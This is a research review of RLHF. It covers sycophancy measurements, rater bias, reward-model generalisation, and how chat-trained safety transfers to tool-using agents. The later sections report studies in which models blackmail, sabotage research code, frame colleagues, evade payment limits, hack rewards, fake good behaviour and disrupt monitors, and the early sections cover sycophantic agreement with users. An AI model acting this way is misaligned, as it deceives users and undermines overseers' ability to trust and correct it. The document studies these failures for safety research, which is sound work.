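Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 102 models opening messages about decisions, such as how to divide an investment, with a note of which way the user was leaning. The models came from 17 companies and included Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and the imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024.

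This measures slant, which isn't always a mistake, since many of the decisions had no right answer. Slant may also do less damage than people fear. In an experiment with 1,500 participants, talking to a slanted chatbot still brought people with opposing leanings closer together, perhaps because they discounted the flattery and used the information.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) uses a stricter measure, which counts agreement only when the user's claim called for a challenge. Across 14 models, the rate of such agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% on 3,298 messages designed to invite it. Adding a short profile of the user just before the message raised the rate in every model, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for the much older GPT-4o Mini. Because this was a stress test, such agreement is probably less common in ordinary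 conversations.

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared ten models on conflicts at home and at work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, and GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 were among the most. Many models validated users more in personal disputes than in professional ones.

Sycophancy remains common, but its rate varies greatly between models. A near-zero rate on a test designed to provoke it suggests that developers can remove most of it, at least in the forms they know how to measure.

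### How much of it comes from raters?

Sharma and colleagues made human raters seem the obvious cause of models' undue agreement with users, but newer work partly weakens that case. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human comparisons. In the one from Anthropic, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, with the rest tied. That 10.6-point gap was the largest of the three. Much of the agreement was also deserved, because users are often right.

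The pattern was worse in some datasets. When users made a moral or interpersonal claim that was plainly wrong, voters on Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries, they favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. Agreement can cause trouble even when the user is right, because a reward model trained on many examples of users being praised for being right may simply learn that agreement earns a high score.

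Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for the stage of training at which sycophancy appears. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, they measured it after each stage in three small open models, using three benchmarks. On the personal-advice benchmark, Tülu 3 scored 47.5% after pretraining, 74.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 73.7% after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 4.2 points.

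Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found two behaviours with different origins. Pretrained models already shift towards an answer suggested in the question, and shift further if the suggestion comes from a professor. This makes sense for a model of human text, in which professors are usually right. But pretrained models mostly keep their answer when a user objects without giving a reason. Every model with later training abandons correct answers more readily than the pretrained model it came from.

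Human preferences probably strengthen sycophancy more often than they create it. The studies of open models don't settle this, because the three models Yang and colleagues tested were trained with DPO or a similar method instead of RLHF. Supervised fine-tuning may also pass on raters' preferences indirectly, because developers often use other models to write the example answers. If those models had learned to please raters, a new model could learn to do the same by imitating them.

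### Would better feedback fix it?

A defender of RLHF can reply that poor feedback is at fault here, not the method, and Wen and colleagues have good evidence for that. When they repeated their training with a reward for being right instead of seeming right, accuracy rose, and the models misled evaluators far less when they were wrong.

It is harder to say how much improvement a developer can get without knowing the right answers. Giving raters more time did not prevent the problem in the reading experiment. One of the reward models had learned from people who worked without a time limit, and the model trained against it still became much more misleading to evaluators who had three minutes.

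The choice of raters and their instructions may matter more. The contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment suggests this, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on either dataset to see whether the difference carried over to the models. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own questions, because they hold the misconceptions those questions contain, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users are an especially risky source of reward, since users are always rating answers to their own questions.

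Assistance from models should help raters who lack time or knowledge, and OpenAI's critic models did help contractors find bugs. But Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of such assistance hadn't tested it on errors that training had made persuasive. Using a model to grade answers can also bring the problem back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", though nobody had mentioned sycophancy in the request. A small model trained on 20 sets of instructions like these agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values. The researchers had picked the 20 values because they tended to cause trouble,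 so a typical set of instructions would probably do less harm.

An easier remedy is to prompt the reward model to prefer truthful answers. Sharma and colleagues did this by adding a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The same reward model then chose less sycophantic answers, but it still did much worse than an ideal judge that always prefers the truth. When choosing from 4,096 candidate answers about the hardest misconceptions, the reward model without the added exchange picked a sycophantic one about 75% of the time. The ideal judge did so about 25% of the time, because it can't pick a truthful answer if the model hasn't written one.

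Developers can also subtract a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making such answers more common. For the lemon tree, this penalty is 0.41, equal to the advantage the raters gave the wrong diagnosis, and the model goes back to giving that diagnosis 30% of the time. The penalty cancels the raters' influence but leaves any sycophancy the model already had. Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with it, though they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

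Such a penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. A penalty for unsupported claims has the same weakness. It would probably discourage the confident diagnosis of the lemon tree, but it could also reward a wrong answer that cites an impressive reference.

The reply about poor feedback is therefore correct but less comforting than it sounds, because developers need raters most for hard-to-check work, which raters are also most likely to judge by appearance.

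### When the model learns the mistake well

All of these failures can happen on familiar questions. The model misdiagnoses the same lemon tree the raters considered because they preferred the wrong diagnosis. If they had preferred the right one and the model had then misdiagnosed an orange tree, it would have failed to generalise, and more ratings of orange trees could help. But if raters prefer wrong diagnoses, more ratings would teach the model to be confidently wrong about orange trees too.

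A mistake in the ratings does more harm when the model generalises well. In Wen's experiment, the researchers rewarded a programming model for passing two simple tests for each problem. Its faulty programs then passed new tests that evaluators made up. The model had generalised very well from the rewarded tests to others of the kind that people write in a hurry.

A developer can distinguish bad ratings from poor generalization by having an expert with plenty of time judge some of the rated cases. If the model's answers match the raters' judgments but not the expert's, the ratings need correcting. If the raters and the expert agree and the model fails only on new cases, it has generalized poorly from good ratings.

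One test of a model's judgement is whether it avoids its teachers' mistakes, and RLHF on its own trains a model to fail that test. The policy gets a lower reward for the careful answer about the lemon tree than for the confident one. It can still pass if it already favoured the careful answer before training and the training kept it close to the starting model. If the starting model had given the wrong diagnosis only 1% of the time, training with β = 0.5 would have raised that to about 2%, and training with β = 0.1 would have raised it to 37%.

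## Does the training carry over to prompts nobody rated?

Suppose the raters had correctly preferred the answer about overwatering for the lemon tree. A gardener now asks the trained model about an orange tree, which no rater considered.

For the gardener to get a good answer, the training has to carry over in three ways. First, the gardener has to want roughly what the raters wanted. Someone reading on a phone in a greenhouse may not need the long explanation that a rater at a desk preferred. Second, the reward model must have sensibly scored answers unlike those the raters compared, because the policy kept producing new ones during training. Third, the policy has to apply what it learned from its training prompts to a prompt about oranges, without a reward model to correct it.

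Any of these kinds of transfer can fail while the others hold. A reward model might score answers about orange trees perfectly, but that won't help the gardener if the policy learned only a fact about lemons. A policy can also do well on subjects where the reward model's scores would have been useless. Many experiments test several kinds at once, so a good result doesn't always show which of them worked.

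### From Reddit posts to the news

OpenAI ran an early test of transfer to new prompts in *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020). Raters compared summaries of Reddit posts, about two thirds of which were about relationships. OpenAI trained a reward model on the comparisons, used it to train a policy, and then gave the policy news articles to summarise. The articles were more than twice as long as the posts and very different in style.

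The policy's summaries were nearly as good as the reference summaries people had written for the same articles. In a post of the same title, OpenAI adds that when it controlled for length, raters scored the summaries from its 6.7-billion-parameter model above the human ones. The policy had learned to write short summaries, which probably lowered its scores against longer ones that could cover more of the article.

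The model had read plenty of news in pretraining, so news was missing only from the human feedback. A comparison with human writers also can't show how much the feedback contributed, because a model trained only to imitate good summaries might have summarized news just as well.

### Other people and other languages

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank answers to about 33,000 prompts, which came from customers and from the contractors themselves. The team then tested the models on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it came from, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 received a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

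Many of the raters who preferred InstructGPT had also supplied its training data, so the model might have learned only their particular tastes. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second group who had supplied none, and these raters preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The team also divided the original raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters they had learned from and 69.6% of those made by the others. Guessing would get 50%, so the reward models kept about seven eighths of their advantage over guessing with new raters.

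This is good evidence that the raters' preferences weren't peculiar to them, but weaker evidence that people in general share them. The second group came from the same two suppliers as the first, and most of the original raters were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one person judge each comparison, so we can't tell from the data where a minority of raters would have consistently disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues say that they aligned the model to a particular group of people, not to human values in general.

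The evidence on other languages and code consists of examples. More than 96% of the training data was in English. When Ouyang and colleagues asked in French for a story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with three more ideas for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story. When they asked what a list in a short program was for, GPT-3 produced a set of multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave an explanation. The team took this as a sign that InstructGPT had learned to follow instructions in general. However, they chose these prompts to illustrate the effect and didn't measure how often it occurred. InstructGPT's explanation of the program was slightly wrong, and it often replied in English to prompts in other languages.

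Pretraining probably made this transfer easier. GPT-3 could already write French, and it correctly answered the question about the program roughly half the time, so feedback only had to draw out these abilities.

InstructGPT's success on new prompts also came partly from training on the kind of prompts that customers send. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of standard language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Both models did slightly worse on customers' requests than the SFT model, which had learned from about 13,000 prompts. The team point out that such collections favour tasks that are easy to mark, such as classification and short factual questions, and these tasks made up only about 18% of what customers wanted.

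Training on those prompts also made the model worse at several standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing some of the original next-token training into the reinforcement learning reversed most of the decline. A larger KL penalty did not, although it kept the policy closer to the earlier model, which had done better on these tests.

### Feedback compared with imitation

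Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made the comparison with imitation that was missing from the summarisation results. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on OpenAI's Reddit data, which included about 64,000 comparisons, and tested it on news. They also took models that other researchers had trained to follow instructions and tested them on new instructions of the same kind, on AlpacaEval (a mixture of instructions from other sources), and on a harder set in which each instruction contained several steps. They used GPT-4 instead of human judges to compare each answer with a reference answer.

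The RLHF models beat the SFT models on every test set. But a model can do better than another on unfamiliar prompts and still show a larger drop from its performance on familiar ones. Suppose one model beats the reference answer 50% of the time on familiar prompts and 40% on unfamiliar ones, while a second model goes from 40% to 32%. The first model is better on both kinds of prompt, but its win rate falls by ten percentage points and the second model's falls by eight.

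Kirk and colleagues found that performance fell by about the same amount for RLHF and SFT on news articles and AlpacaEval, but fell much less for RLHF on the instructions with several steps. This suggests that the advantage of RLHF grows as prompts become less familiar, but the pattern depends heavily on one difficult test set. They call the results "mixed" once they allow for how well each model did on familiar prompts.

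Their experiment on summaries also suggests that the reward model carried over well to news, and that the drop in performance came from the model writing the summaries. The reward model predicted 75.8% of raters' choices on Reddit posts and 71.6% on news. Raters agreed with one another less about news, which lowers the best possible score, so the reward model may not have got any worse. Kirk and colleagues also had the SFT model write 16 summaries of each text and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. With this method, performance dropped as much on news as it did with the SFT model alone. If the reward model had become less accurate on news, its errors should have made the drop larger.

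RLHF also made the answers more alike. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from each model. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more similar in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, but there was no meaningful difference in how often they contradicted one another. Summaries of different posts also became more alike, though to a lesser extent.

A method that moves probability towards high-scoring answers is likely to lose some variety. By the formula for the best policy, a larger β should restore the variety, but in the experiment it reduced both quality and variety. The formula describes the best possible policy, and actual training may end up with a different one.

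These are all early results, from models far weaker than those of 2026. In the comparison by Kirk's team, the RLHF models tended to write longer answers, so any bias toward length in GPT-4's scoring would have inflated their scores. Better pretrained models may transfer what they learn from feedback more easily, but we can't tell from these experiments how much more easily.

### Where reward models become unreliable

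More recent work has found cases where the reward model itself generalizes poorly. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia trained reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained on 82,000 comparisons. When the team ran RLHF on prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data, misleading scores often made training unstable or caused it to collapse.

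The team therefore took its RLHF prompts from the reward model's own training data. It removed the mathematics and competitive programming prompts because later stages could reward those more reliably with automatic checks. In an early experiment, keeping the mathematics prompts lowered the model's score on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, by 2%.

RLHF nevertheless improved mathematics and programming without any prompts about either. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter model before and after that stage.

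| Benchmark | What it tests | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard | Open-ended requests, with a model as judge | 70.0 | 90.1 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming problems | 56.7 | 67.2 |
| IFEval | Exact instructions | 70.8 | 50.1 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the gains in mathematics and programming to RLHF discouraging repetition and rambling, which let the model fit more of its reasoning within the length limit. The model may not have learned any mathematics from the training.

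The fall on IFEval shows that what a model learns from ratings can carry over to prompts where it does harm. IFEval tests exact instructions that a program can check, such as writing a summary in under 300 words. The reward model favoured qualities that people like in an answer, even when they conflicted with such instructions. The average over these four benchmarks still rose, so reporting only the average would have hidden the 20-point fall. The finished model scored 90.2 on IFEval after later stages that included training with automatic checks on exact instructions.

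Larger reward models were more reliable in this project, while smaller ones scored answers more on style than on overall quality. The project used no KL penalty, which probably made a reliable reward model more important.

A reward model can also fail on familiar topics if its scores don't reflect what a particular user wants. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested 24 reward models on 1,097 sets of four answers. The answers in each set differ in style, such as how formal or technical they are, and each is paired with a prompt it fits best. In a set about the meaning of "armed robbery", the short, formal answer best fits a request for a precise legal definition, while the long, casual one best fits a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers.

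The best reward model picked the right answer from a pair 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best result at picking the right answer out of four was 49%, compared with 25% for guessing. Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice without changing its meaning. The reward model that did best on pairs put the four answers in the same order for all three wordings only 58% of the time.

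RMGAP covers only style, and models wrote all its prompts and answers. Zhou and Li also didn't check whether a higher score leads to a better policy. But the results suggest that many reward models apply a general standard for a good answer and adapt it poorly to the person asking.

Policies can also be sensitive to wording. In image generation, *PromptRL* (2026) reports that one model's score fell from 0.92 to 0.81 when the prompts were paraphrased, although the pretrained model the paper tested performed well on paraphrases.

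Reward models also differ in how well they transfer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains no separate reward model, but its policy contains an implicit one, which scores an answer as β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability after training to its probability before. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared these scores with those of ordinary reward models, using models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The ordinary reward model was more accurate in 52% of experiments on familiar data and in more than 90% on unfamiliar data. The accuracy of the implicit scores fell by an average of 3 percentage points across five kinds of unfamiliar data, and by 7 at most.

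That matters when developers use the scores to label new answers for another round of training. Lin and colleagues ran two such rounds on a small model. The share of the small model's answers that beat GPT-4's rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with an ordinary reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one. Zhou and Li found the same ordering in two versions of Tülu 3, where the separate reward model judged 62.7% of pairs correctly and the DPO policy 55.4%. These results concern how well DPO policies judge answers, and a policy that judges poorly may still write good answers.

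### A bound on the error

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a limit on how misleading a policy's measured performance can be. Developers measure the reward model's scores, minus the KL penalty, on a sample of prompts. They would like to know the same quantity for all the prompts the policy will face, with true quality in place of the scores. With high probability, and under some technical conditions, the gap between the two satisfies

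gap ≤ sampling error + C × √L + clipping error

The sampling error comes from testing a limited number of prompts and answers. Developers can halve it by testing four times as many prompts, without anyone rating the answers. Generating more answers to the same prompts helps less, because it doesn't make up for having too few prompts.

The clipping error comes from how developers estimate the KL penalty. A few extreme answers can distort the average, so developers often cap how much each answer contributes. The cap reduces noise but changes what they are measuring. More data can't remove this error, and raising the cap reduces it but increases the noise.

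The middle term, the reward-shift error, is the part that fresh human data can reduce. L is the reward model's average squared error on the kind of data it learned from. C measures how far the policy's prompts and answers have moved from that data. It equals 1 if they haven't moved and grows as the policy gives more answers of kinds that were rare in the data.

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, and 1% of the answers in the reward model's data are of some unusual kind. The reward model scores the ordinary answers perfectly but gives every unusual one a 1 when it should get a 0. L is then 0.01 and √L is 0.1. Training then shifts the policy until half its answers are the unusual kind. C rises to about 5, so the bound on the average error rises to about 0.5. The actual average error is also 0.5, since half the scores are wrong by a full point.

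If raters compare the policy's current answers, half of the new data will be unusual. On this data, C is 1 and L is 0.5, so the mistake is obvious and retraining can correct it. This is the mathematical reason to collect new ratings as the policy changes. If the original data had contained no unusual answers, the bound would have given no guarantee.

C is at most the product of two factors, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in the policy's answers. Nvidia avoided the change in prompts by reusing the reward model's prompts in training, but the answers could still drift. Once people use the model, they also write their own prompts.

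The bound is more useful as a list of causes than as a number to calculate. Developers can't measure L because nobody can observe true quality directly. Tang and colleagues also don't derive how many new ratings a developer should buy, and the bound has no separate term for the difference between the raters and other people, or for mistakes all the raters share.

### New prompts and judgement

A model that succeeds on new prompts hasn't just memorised its training examples, but it may still decide refunds by the date alone. Such a model could handle ten thousand new requests about different products without a mistake, as long as the shop had never ignored a customer's message.

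The move from Reddit to the news leaves the same doubt, because a good news summary is good for much the same reasons as a good Reddit summary, and a model could write both in the same way. A summary of a medicine leaflet is different, because one rare side effect may matter more to a patient than the main points. The news test doesn't show whether the model would include that side effect.

InstructGPT had trouble with some unusual questions. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was no clear answer, but that some experts thought the sock helped the brain out of its altered state. When they asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspect that raters had rewarded cautious answers because they were instructed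 to value humility, and that the training data contained few questions with false premises.

The model's cautious tone had carried over to both questions without the reason for caution. Someone who understood that reason would have doubted the premise about socks and answered the pumpkin question with confidence. Ouyang and colleagues expected that collecting examples of such failures would greatly reduce both problems. That is probably right, but the examples would help partly by making false premises another familiar kind of prompt.

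*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) uses a deliberately artificial model to show that reinforcement learning can raise accuracy on questions with one label while reducing it to zero on the same questions with another label.

Of the experiments here, RMGAP comes closest to testing whether a judgement changes when a relevant fact does. The right answer about armed robbery depends on who is asking, and even the best reward models often missed the difference. But RMGAP tests only reward models, and a policy might do better or worse.

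Transfer to new prompts of a familiar kind is still useful, and it may be all a news website needs to summarise more news. The shop rarely gets cases that call for judgement, so its model could handle a thousand ordinary requests correctly before a customer writes on day 34 about an unanswered message.

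## Does good behaviour in conversation carry over to acting with tools?

Suppose the shop lets the model issue refunds itself, instead of having staff carry out its decisions. The model can now look up orders, search old messages, send emails and move money. Researchers call this an agentic setting, in which the model uses tools to take actions over many steps as well as conversing.

Tools make some judgements easier. A model that can search the shop's records can find the message from day 3 without taking the customer's word for it. But acting with tools differs greatly from the rated conversations. Much of what the model reads comes from databases and error messages, not from a person asking for help. Its output may be a tool call, which is structured text that makes a program do something, and a rater who compared two polite explanations did not judge tool calls. Mistakes can also do more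 harm, because staff can overrule a bad reply but may be unable to recover a payment.

Long tasks also leave more room for error. If a model takes the right step 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets through 50 steps without a mistake only about 61% of the time. In practice one wrong step may lead to others, since each step depends on the results of earlier ones.

Safety training covers fewer kinds of input than a model can handle. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (*Behavior Beyond Text*, 2026) point out that developers still train and test refusals overwhelmingly on text, so a model that has learned to write "I can't help with that" may not have learned to refrain from making a harmful tool call.

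### The same request with and without a tool

The simplest experiments give a model the same task twice, once as a chatbot and once with tools. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) told two models that no payment could exceed $1,000 and that they must not split a larger payment to get round the limit. In one example, a model asked to move $2,000 as an internal correction refused and cited the limit when it had no tools, but sent $1,000 twice when it had a payment tool.

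Llama 3.1 70B never recommended breaking the rules in text. With the tool, it broke them or tried to on 63% of plainly worded requests, and on 85% of those that presented the payment as something like an internal adjustment. The rate was only 12% when the request described an emergency, so pressure doesn't explain the violations. Mistral 7B obeyed the rules on every plain request but broke them on 76% of those worded as internal adjustments. The comparison slightly favours the text-only setting, since a model that can't make payments can only go wrong by giving bad advice. Both models are also weak by 2026 standards.

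Gupta and colleagues tested five open models on 384 harmful requests each, in finance, healthcare, education and law. For each request that a model refused in chat, they checked whether it made a forbidden tool call when given a matching request with tools available. The models did so for between 10% and 52% of the requests they had refused. Qwen3-14B, the worst, refused about 290 requests in chat and then made unsafe calls on about 150 of them. Command R 7B had the best result, but it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

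Compared with neutral instructions, a safety reminder in the model's standing instructions cut the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

Stronger models have the same problem in some form. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Each sometimes refused a request in its final reply after it had already made the forbidden tool call. Anyone who checked only the reply would have marked it as safe. Many of the requests were deliberate attempts to provoke violations, so the results don't show how often this happens in normal use.

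### Blackmail in a fictional company

In those experiments the user asks for something forbidden. Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment tested whether models would choose harmful actions that nobody had requested. It placed models from several developers in simulated businesses, gave them access to sensitive information, and threatened their goals or their continued operation. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises the study as finding that models sometimes chose harm when it was the most direct way to continue pursuing their assigned objective. Some resorted to blackmail, and in an extreme version some declined to take an action that would have saved a life.

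*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Claude Sonnet 4, from Anthropic's best model family at the time, on three dilemmas of this kind. The model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it took the harmful option 22% of the time on average. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. Later Claude models do much better, after Anthropic changed that training.

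Critics object that the dilemmas are artificial. The researchers designed them so that harm was the easiest way to reach the goal. *The Shadow Self* (2026) criticizes such studies for relying on a few hand-crafted scenarios. A model might also treat such obviously dramatic scenarios as fiction. Kutasov and colleagues largely accept this last point. They think Claude took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI systems in stories often do. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, which fits their explanation.

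Even if a model misbehaves because a test scene resembles fiction, the behaviour could still cause harm. An agent in a real company may come across evidence of fraud or a plan to replace it, and either could resemble the start of a story. A model with good judgement would behave well whether or not it believed the scene was real. However, a rate of 22% in three artificial situations built to tempt a model can't be used to estimate how often an agent would blackmail somebody during ordinary office work.

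Researchers can also write more lifelike scenarios and have people check them. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models and had 100 participants rate a sample of its scenarios for realism, with an average score of 4.10 out of 5. This answers the objection only in part, because those were different scenarios, and people's ratings don't show whether a model found them realistic.

Good results on other tests don't reliably predict how a model will act in these dilemmas. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on records of tool use. Even harmless records raised its rate of blackmail and leaking information to 15.5%, and a more ordinary collection of tool calls raised it to 7.3%, but its scores on tests for scheming and for faking good behaviour stayed at 0%. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained three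 versions of a small open model to follow a written constitution. All three seemed as well behaved as the original on chat questions, but two took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original in the agentic dilemmas.

### Narrow training with wide effects

If Kutasov's team is right, Claude 4 misbehaved because its safety training hadn't reached this kind of situation. Training can also have much broader effects than anyone intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

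A control experiment suggests why this happened. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the same insecure code had no such effect on ordinary questions if users had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The model seems to have learned what sort of assistant would give each answer. Slipping a flaw into a customer's program suggests malice, but an ordinary helpful assistant would write the same flaw for a teacher who asked for it.

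In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on incorrect advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. When a user needed money quickly, a GPT-4o trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect when a grader rewarded wrong answers, so a model can develop a bad character from scores alone. This is worrying for RLHF, since raters sometimes reward wrong answers too. But Wang's graders rewarded errors systematically, and raters' slight preference for confident mistakes may not do the same damage.

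The OpenAI team also examined the models with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate patterns called features. One feature, which they labelled a toxic persona, was active in every emergently misaligned model they tested. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports features with similar effects in four open models and connects them to web texts about villains and domination. Pretraining therefore gives a model bad characters that later training can bring out, as well as the good concepts that help feedback generalise. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across test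 questions.

On Wang's tests, about 200 harmless examples undid the effect of the insecure code. A developer shouldn't rely on that result, because misalignment that is rare on ordinary questions can still be common on prompts that resemble code. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of one part insecure code to four parts helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the figure was 22.3% when the instructions asked for answers in a code-like format. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code worked far better and left a rate of 0.41% on the code-like prompts, though this was still about ten times the rate on ordinary ones.

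The same pattern appeared with recipes when a fifth of the training examples were fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient. The model behaved normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

### Cheating on code and the limits of chat training

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research looked for emergent misalignment in reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Companies routinely train models this way, whereas none would deliberately train its assistant on poisonous recipes. The paper concerns reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task. For instance, a model might make its program exit before the tests have run.

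The researchers gave a pretrained model information about such tricks, in the prompt for some versions and through synthetic document training for others. Synthetic document training is further training on machine-written texts that describe something rather than demonstrate answers. The model then practised on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training. When it learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and fake good behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary on the paper, recounts that when the researchers set the model to work on the code for this project, it purposely wrote a weak tool for detecting its own misalignment.

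MacDiarmid's team next tried to repair the model using RLHF with ordinary chat-like prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-like tests, which resembled the training, but it still misbehaved in agentic ones and went on sabotaging the research code. This experiment is the most direct test here of whether conversational training carries over, because the researchers knew the model was misbehaving before they applied RLHF. A company that tested the model only in conversation would have missed the remaining misbehaviour.

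The main weakness of the evidence is that outsiders can't rerun the experiment. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) criticises its reliance on a closed model and its limited reporting of training details. For *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the experiment with open models and about 70,000 synthetic documents. Both Olmo models learned to cheat from the documents, but the two GPT-OSS models didn't. These are the rates of misaligned behaviour in the four runs in which the model learned to cheat.

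| Model and run | Betley's general questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7% | 15% | 15% |

A developer who asked only the general questions would have missed most of the misbehaviour. Cheating can't explain all of it, though. The smaller Olmo model drifted slightly towards misbehaviour even when the researchers closed the loopholes, and in two of the four models the documents raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning. Golechha and colleagues also didn't apply chat-style RLHF after the cheating, so they didn't test the most important part of the Anthropic result.

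Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, found no spread. They let Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B discover tricks for themselves on a wide range of programming tasks. Both came to cheat often, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But they scored about zero on MacDiarmid's six tests of misalignment, except for one that Kimi had sometimes failed before the training. Supervised fine-tuning did make both models emergently misaligned, so neither was immune. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that varied tasks may teach a collection of tricks rather than a bad character, and that synthetic documents may lead a model to link cheating with malice. One reader commented that several earlier attempts to produce the effect had failed and gone unpublished. If so, cheating spreads less reliably than the published studies suggest.

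MacDiarmid and colleagues report three remedies that worked. One is to stop the cheating by making sure that no trick earns the reward. According to Mowshowitz, deleting examples of cheating from the training data didn't help, but making the tricks fail half the time roughly halved the effect. Another remedy is to make the RLHF safety training more varied by including more than chat. The success of this remedy is encouraging for defenders of RLHF, because it suggests that much of the failure came from the choice of prompts rather than from learning from feedback itself.

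The oddest remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions present cheating as acceptable. The model then learns to cheat without becoming malicious elsewhere. This fits Betley's control experiment, where the same code did no wider harm when the user had a good reason for requesting it. The permission may have to be given during training itself. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), such prompts prevented misalignment, but about 56,000 synthetic documents describing cheating as compatible with good behaviour did not.

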